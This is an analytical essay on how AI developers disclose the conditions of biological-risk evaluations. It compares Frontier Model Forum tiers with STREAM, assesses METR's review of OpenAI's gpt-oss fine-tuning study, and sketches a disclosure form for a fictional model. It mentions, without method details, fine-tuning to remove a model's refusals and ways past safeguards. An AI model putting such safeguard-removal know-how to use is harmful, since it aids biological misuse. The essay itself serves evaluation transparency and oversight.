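The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (18 March 2025) sorts the details of biological tests into three tiers by who should see them. The Forum is an industry body, and the brief reflects preliminary thinking among its member companies. The first tier is public, and the second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. The third is private, for the developer and others directly responsible for managing the risk.

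The Forum puts in-depth test methods and "high-level model enhancements", which include fine-tuning and scaffolding, in the second tier. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues instead want elicitation methods in the public report by default. A developer can omit sensitive details without losing credit if it confirms that it gave them to an independent party, which then provides an attestation.

| Detail | What an attacker gains | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
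|---|---|---|---|
| That testers used tools or a scaffold | Almost nothing | Can be public as a broad principle | Public |
| Hours of effort | A rough idea of the work involved | Can be public | Public for full credit |
| Detailed fine-tuning methods, prompts and scaffold designs | Work to copy | Trusted networks | Public for full credit, or attestation |
| Data used to train the model on biology | A guide to what to collect | Private | Described publicly for full credit, or attestation |
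| A working way past a model's safeguards | Direct help until someone fixes it | Private | Withheld if a third party has seen it |

The first two rows show more agreement than the tiers suggest. In a footnote, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers might publish the hours they spent and general principles such as tool use. It also reports that many experts wanted model enhancements to be fully public, but that there wasn't enough consensus.

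The larger difference is in what the public learns when a detail stays secret. A developer could share everything in the second tier with a trusted network and leave ordinary readers no better informed, because nobody in the network has to comment publicly. With an attestation, readers at least know that someone outside the company has looked at the detail. McCaslin and colleagues allow one for any detail that a developer reasonably believes would be wrong to publish, including proprietary methods. If a developer could show how thorough its elicitation was only by revealing sensitive details, they want the outside party to vouch for its rigour.

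Developers should disclose test conditions most fully when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The Forum notes that some experts want more transparency about such claims, partly so that outsiders can check them. Disclosure also helps an attacker less in these cases, because the methods failed to bring out the capability. They might still help by working on a stronger model or by showing the attacker what not to try again.

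If a developer describes its elicitation only when results are negative, attackers can treat a missing description as a sign that a model is worth trying. Using a fixed format for every model would avoid most of this risk.

OpenAI has since moved closer to STREAM's position in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends that outside evaluators report the tools, scaffold, safeguards, budget and elicitation methods, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". That exception could cover almost anything unless someone independent checks how the evaluator or developer uses it.

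### What OpenAI held back about gpt-oss

In OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study, Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that describing their procedure could inform attackers. They argued that the benefits of transparency justified publishing because they shared only high-level details, such as the general type of training used to remove refusals. They did not release the retrained model's weights.

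This was a reasonable limit on disclosure. The retrained weights would have helped an attacker most, because the attacker could have run them without repeating any of the work. Readers still got most of what they needed to interpret the scores, though OpenAI could safely have added a rough range for the cost of the fine-tuning.

### METR's review

OpenAI withheld the details of the data, so readers had to rely on outsiders who had seen them. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI says it gave METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang an early draft of the study and non-public details of the datasets, methods and scaffolds. It also held a one-hour question session.

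OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its method instead of repeating the work, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure for worst-case fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) classes methodology reviews as confirmatory assessments, which check the developer's work and whether it supports the conclusions. A review costs far less than repeating the work, but it is limited to what the developer chose to measure.

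METR published its account on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the models came out. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. Recommendations were limited to elicitation or additional tests, and each had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

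| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None were urgent |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

METR writes that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. The model card gives only a combined figure for all reviewers, 11 out of 22. The difference may come from METR's urgent request for clear criteria for the High level, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR considers only partly addressed. Neither organisation gives this explanation.

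METR's count of implemented requests is rough. METR asked for plots of how biology and hacking scores change with more computing at test time, and it counts this request as implemented even though it credits OpenAI with providing the plots for only one test.

Some of the changes clearly mattered. METR had asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, the protocol-debugging test that the verdict relied on heavily. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also followed METR's recommendation to train the model on material closer to the test, which made the small gain on ProtocolQA much more informative.

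In response to the request for criteria, OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds set before testing. It did not show METR the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. The model card gives an indicative threshold of 36.4% for one test, TroubleshootingBench, but readers can't tell which combination of scores would have led OpenAI to classify gpt-oss as High. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them fixed from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests that they update the thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

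METR disclosed one material edit, which also concerned the criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove a mention of differences between the published study and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions. Readers cannot tell whether the earlier draft was clearer about the criteria or simply different.

### What the review lets a reader conclude

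Readers can be fairly confident that OpenAI's fine-tuning was a serious effort. Specialists saw a detailed description of the data and tasks, looked for weaknesses, and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of their urgent points. METR's remaining concerns were about thresholds, which is some evidence that it saw no glaring flaw in the elicitation. However, the scope of its review would have excluded a flaw that took three months to fix, and collecting the larger and better biology dataset that the study lacked might have taken that long.

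METR did not verify the scores. The transcripts it lists came from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, not gpt-oss. OpenAI changed the training after the review, and METR judged the changes from the published study. SecureBio independently tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss, but on different questions.

METR's review therefore only partly meets the standard for an attestation. It confirms that outsiders saw withheld details and describes what they asked OpenAI to change. It contains no overall finding that the elicitation was strong enough to support the negative verdict, and METR wasn't asked whether OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds were valid.

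An attestation's value depends on how well the reviewer can tell strong tests from weak ones. In the earlier invented example, a reader who thought strong and weak elicitation equally likely put the chance of a dangerous capability at 0.14 after a negative result. If a reviewer approves 90% of strong tests and 30% of weak ones, approval raises the probability that the elicitation was strong from 50% to 75%, and the reader's estimate of the chance of a dangerous capability falls to about 0.11.

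Now suppose the developer can edit the review and makes half of the weak tests the reviewer would have rejected look approved. The reviewer then appears to approve 65% of weak tests, and the estimate after an approval is about 0.13, barely better than with no review. Nothing suggests that this happened with METR, but the example shows why reviewers should disclose every material edit and why the terms of publication matter.

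SecureBio has stricter rules for its own assessments. It lets developers read a report in advance and identify confidential business information, but it keeps control of the analysis and the wording. To decide what is too hazardous to publish, it uses an existing list of biological requests that models should refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and government. OpenAI's sample contract terms, by contrast, require the company's written approval before publication, which could prevent a reviewer from following rules like SecureBio's.

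Payment may also put pressure on assessors. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though it says payment never depends on the results and some decline it. An assessor that hopes for more work might still soften its criticism, so readers need to know who paid for the assessment.

### A disclosure statement for a fictional model

A developer could put the essential conditions on half a page. The left column below is a complete statement for an invented closed model, Tern 2, and the right column shows how each line affects the negative verdict.

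| Disclosure statement | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| **Verdict:** Tern 2 is below our danger level for novices. It scored 45% on our main test, and we set the danger line at 60% before testing. | Better elicitation would have to add about 15 points to overturn the verdict. |
| **Attacker assumed:** One person with basic laboratory training, ordinary internet access and less than $10,000. | The verdict doesn't cover experts or well-funded groups. |
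| **Refusals removed:** Done. Method withheld because of misuse. The model then refused fewer than 1% of questions. | Refusals can't explain the low score. |
| **Biology fine-tuning:** Not done. | The verdict needs a new test before the developer releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model. |
| **Web browsing and code execution:** Done. | The verdict covers a novice with these ordinary tools. |
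| **Specialised biological software:** Withheld because of misuse. | Readers should treat this as untested unless the reviewer says otherwise. |
| **Scaffold:** Done. We tried two and reported the better score. Code withheld for commercial reasons. | A single badly chosen scaffold is less likely to explain the score. |
| **Effort:** 200–400 staff hours on elicitation. The last quarter of that time added less than 2 points. | More work of the same kind would probably add little. |
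| **Reviewer:** The Northgate Institute read all the withheld details and a sample of Tern 2's transcripts. It ran no tests. We paid its costs and requested no edits. | Someone outside the company has checked the methods, but the scores still rest on the developer's word. |

The statement contains nothing an attacker could copy, yet it supports a fairly strong negative verdict for a novice using the model through the company's own service. The score is well below the threshold, refusals didn't cause the low score, and further effort had almost stopped raising it.

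The fine-tuning line limits the verdict most. If the developer had left it out, some readers would have assumed that "200–400 staff hours on elicitation" included training on biology. If it had instead written, "Done: 2–4 weeks on general biology, which added 3 points," the verdict would hold up better if someone stole the weights, because readers would know that one plausible attempt to improve the model had fallen far short of the 15 points needed. They still wouldn't know how much the model could improve with better data.

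"Withheld" can refer to how the testers did something or to whether they did it at all. Tern 2's developer withholds only the method it used to remove refusals, so readers lose little because they still know the result. For specialised software, it withholds whether it tested at all. That might be justified if naming the software would point attackers towards a particular weakness, but it gives readers no reassurance about specialised software. Developers should therefore refuse to say whether they took a step only as a last resort, and should then ask the reviewer to state whether the omission affects the verdict.

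Ranges are precise enough for most purposes. The difference between 20 and 300 hours could change a reader's conclusions, but the difference between 300 and 320 would not. Competitors might also learn something about the company's costs from exact figures.

For an open-weight model, the developer would have to assume a much more capable attacker, and a report that listed biology fine-tuning as "Not done" would offer little support for its verdict. The misuse concern is also stronger, because an attacker could apply any published method directly to the downloaded model. The Forum suggests that a developer might reveal a vulnerability after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months. But a developer can't fix copies already downloaded, so waiting may not make the details safer to publish. A reviewer who can see the details privately is therefore most valuable for open-weight models.

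### Would it become box-ticking?

A form like this encourages developers to do the minimum for each item. A team could connect a browser that fails on most pages, try two nearly identical scaffolds, spend 200 hours in meetings and still write "Done" for all three. The completed form might then give readers more confidence in a poor test than they would have had with no statement.

The objection holds for yes-or-no answers. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million could have truthfully ticked a box marked "large computing budget" and missed much of what the model could do. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

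Asking developers to report results as well as activities makes token efforts easier to spot. Tern 2's statement includes the refusal rate after refusal removal and the points gained in the last quarter of the work. A developer with a broken browser could still write "Done", but the fault would be harder to hide if the developer also had to report how much browsing changed the score. McCaslin and colleagues took a similar approach with STREAM, replacing vague prompts with concrete questions and removing items that gave outside reviewers little information.

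"Not done" also has to be an acceptable answer. If regulators or journalists treat every "Not done" as a failure, developers will run a superficial fine-tuning test to avoid writing it, and readers will lose the clearest information on the form. A developer that skips a test should have to narrow its verdict, as Tern 2's developer does, but shouldn't be penalised for admitting the gap.

A form can be accurate but misleading, and the main protection against this is the reviewer, who needs to see transcripts from the model being judged. A few dozen transcripts would probably be enough to notice a browser that kept failing or two scaffolds that behaved identically. Staff hours are the easiest entry to inflate and the hardest to check, so readers should give them less weight than the change in score.
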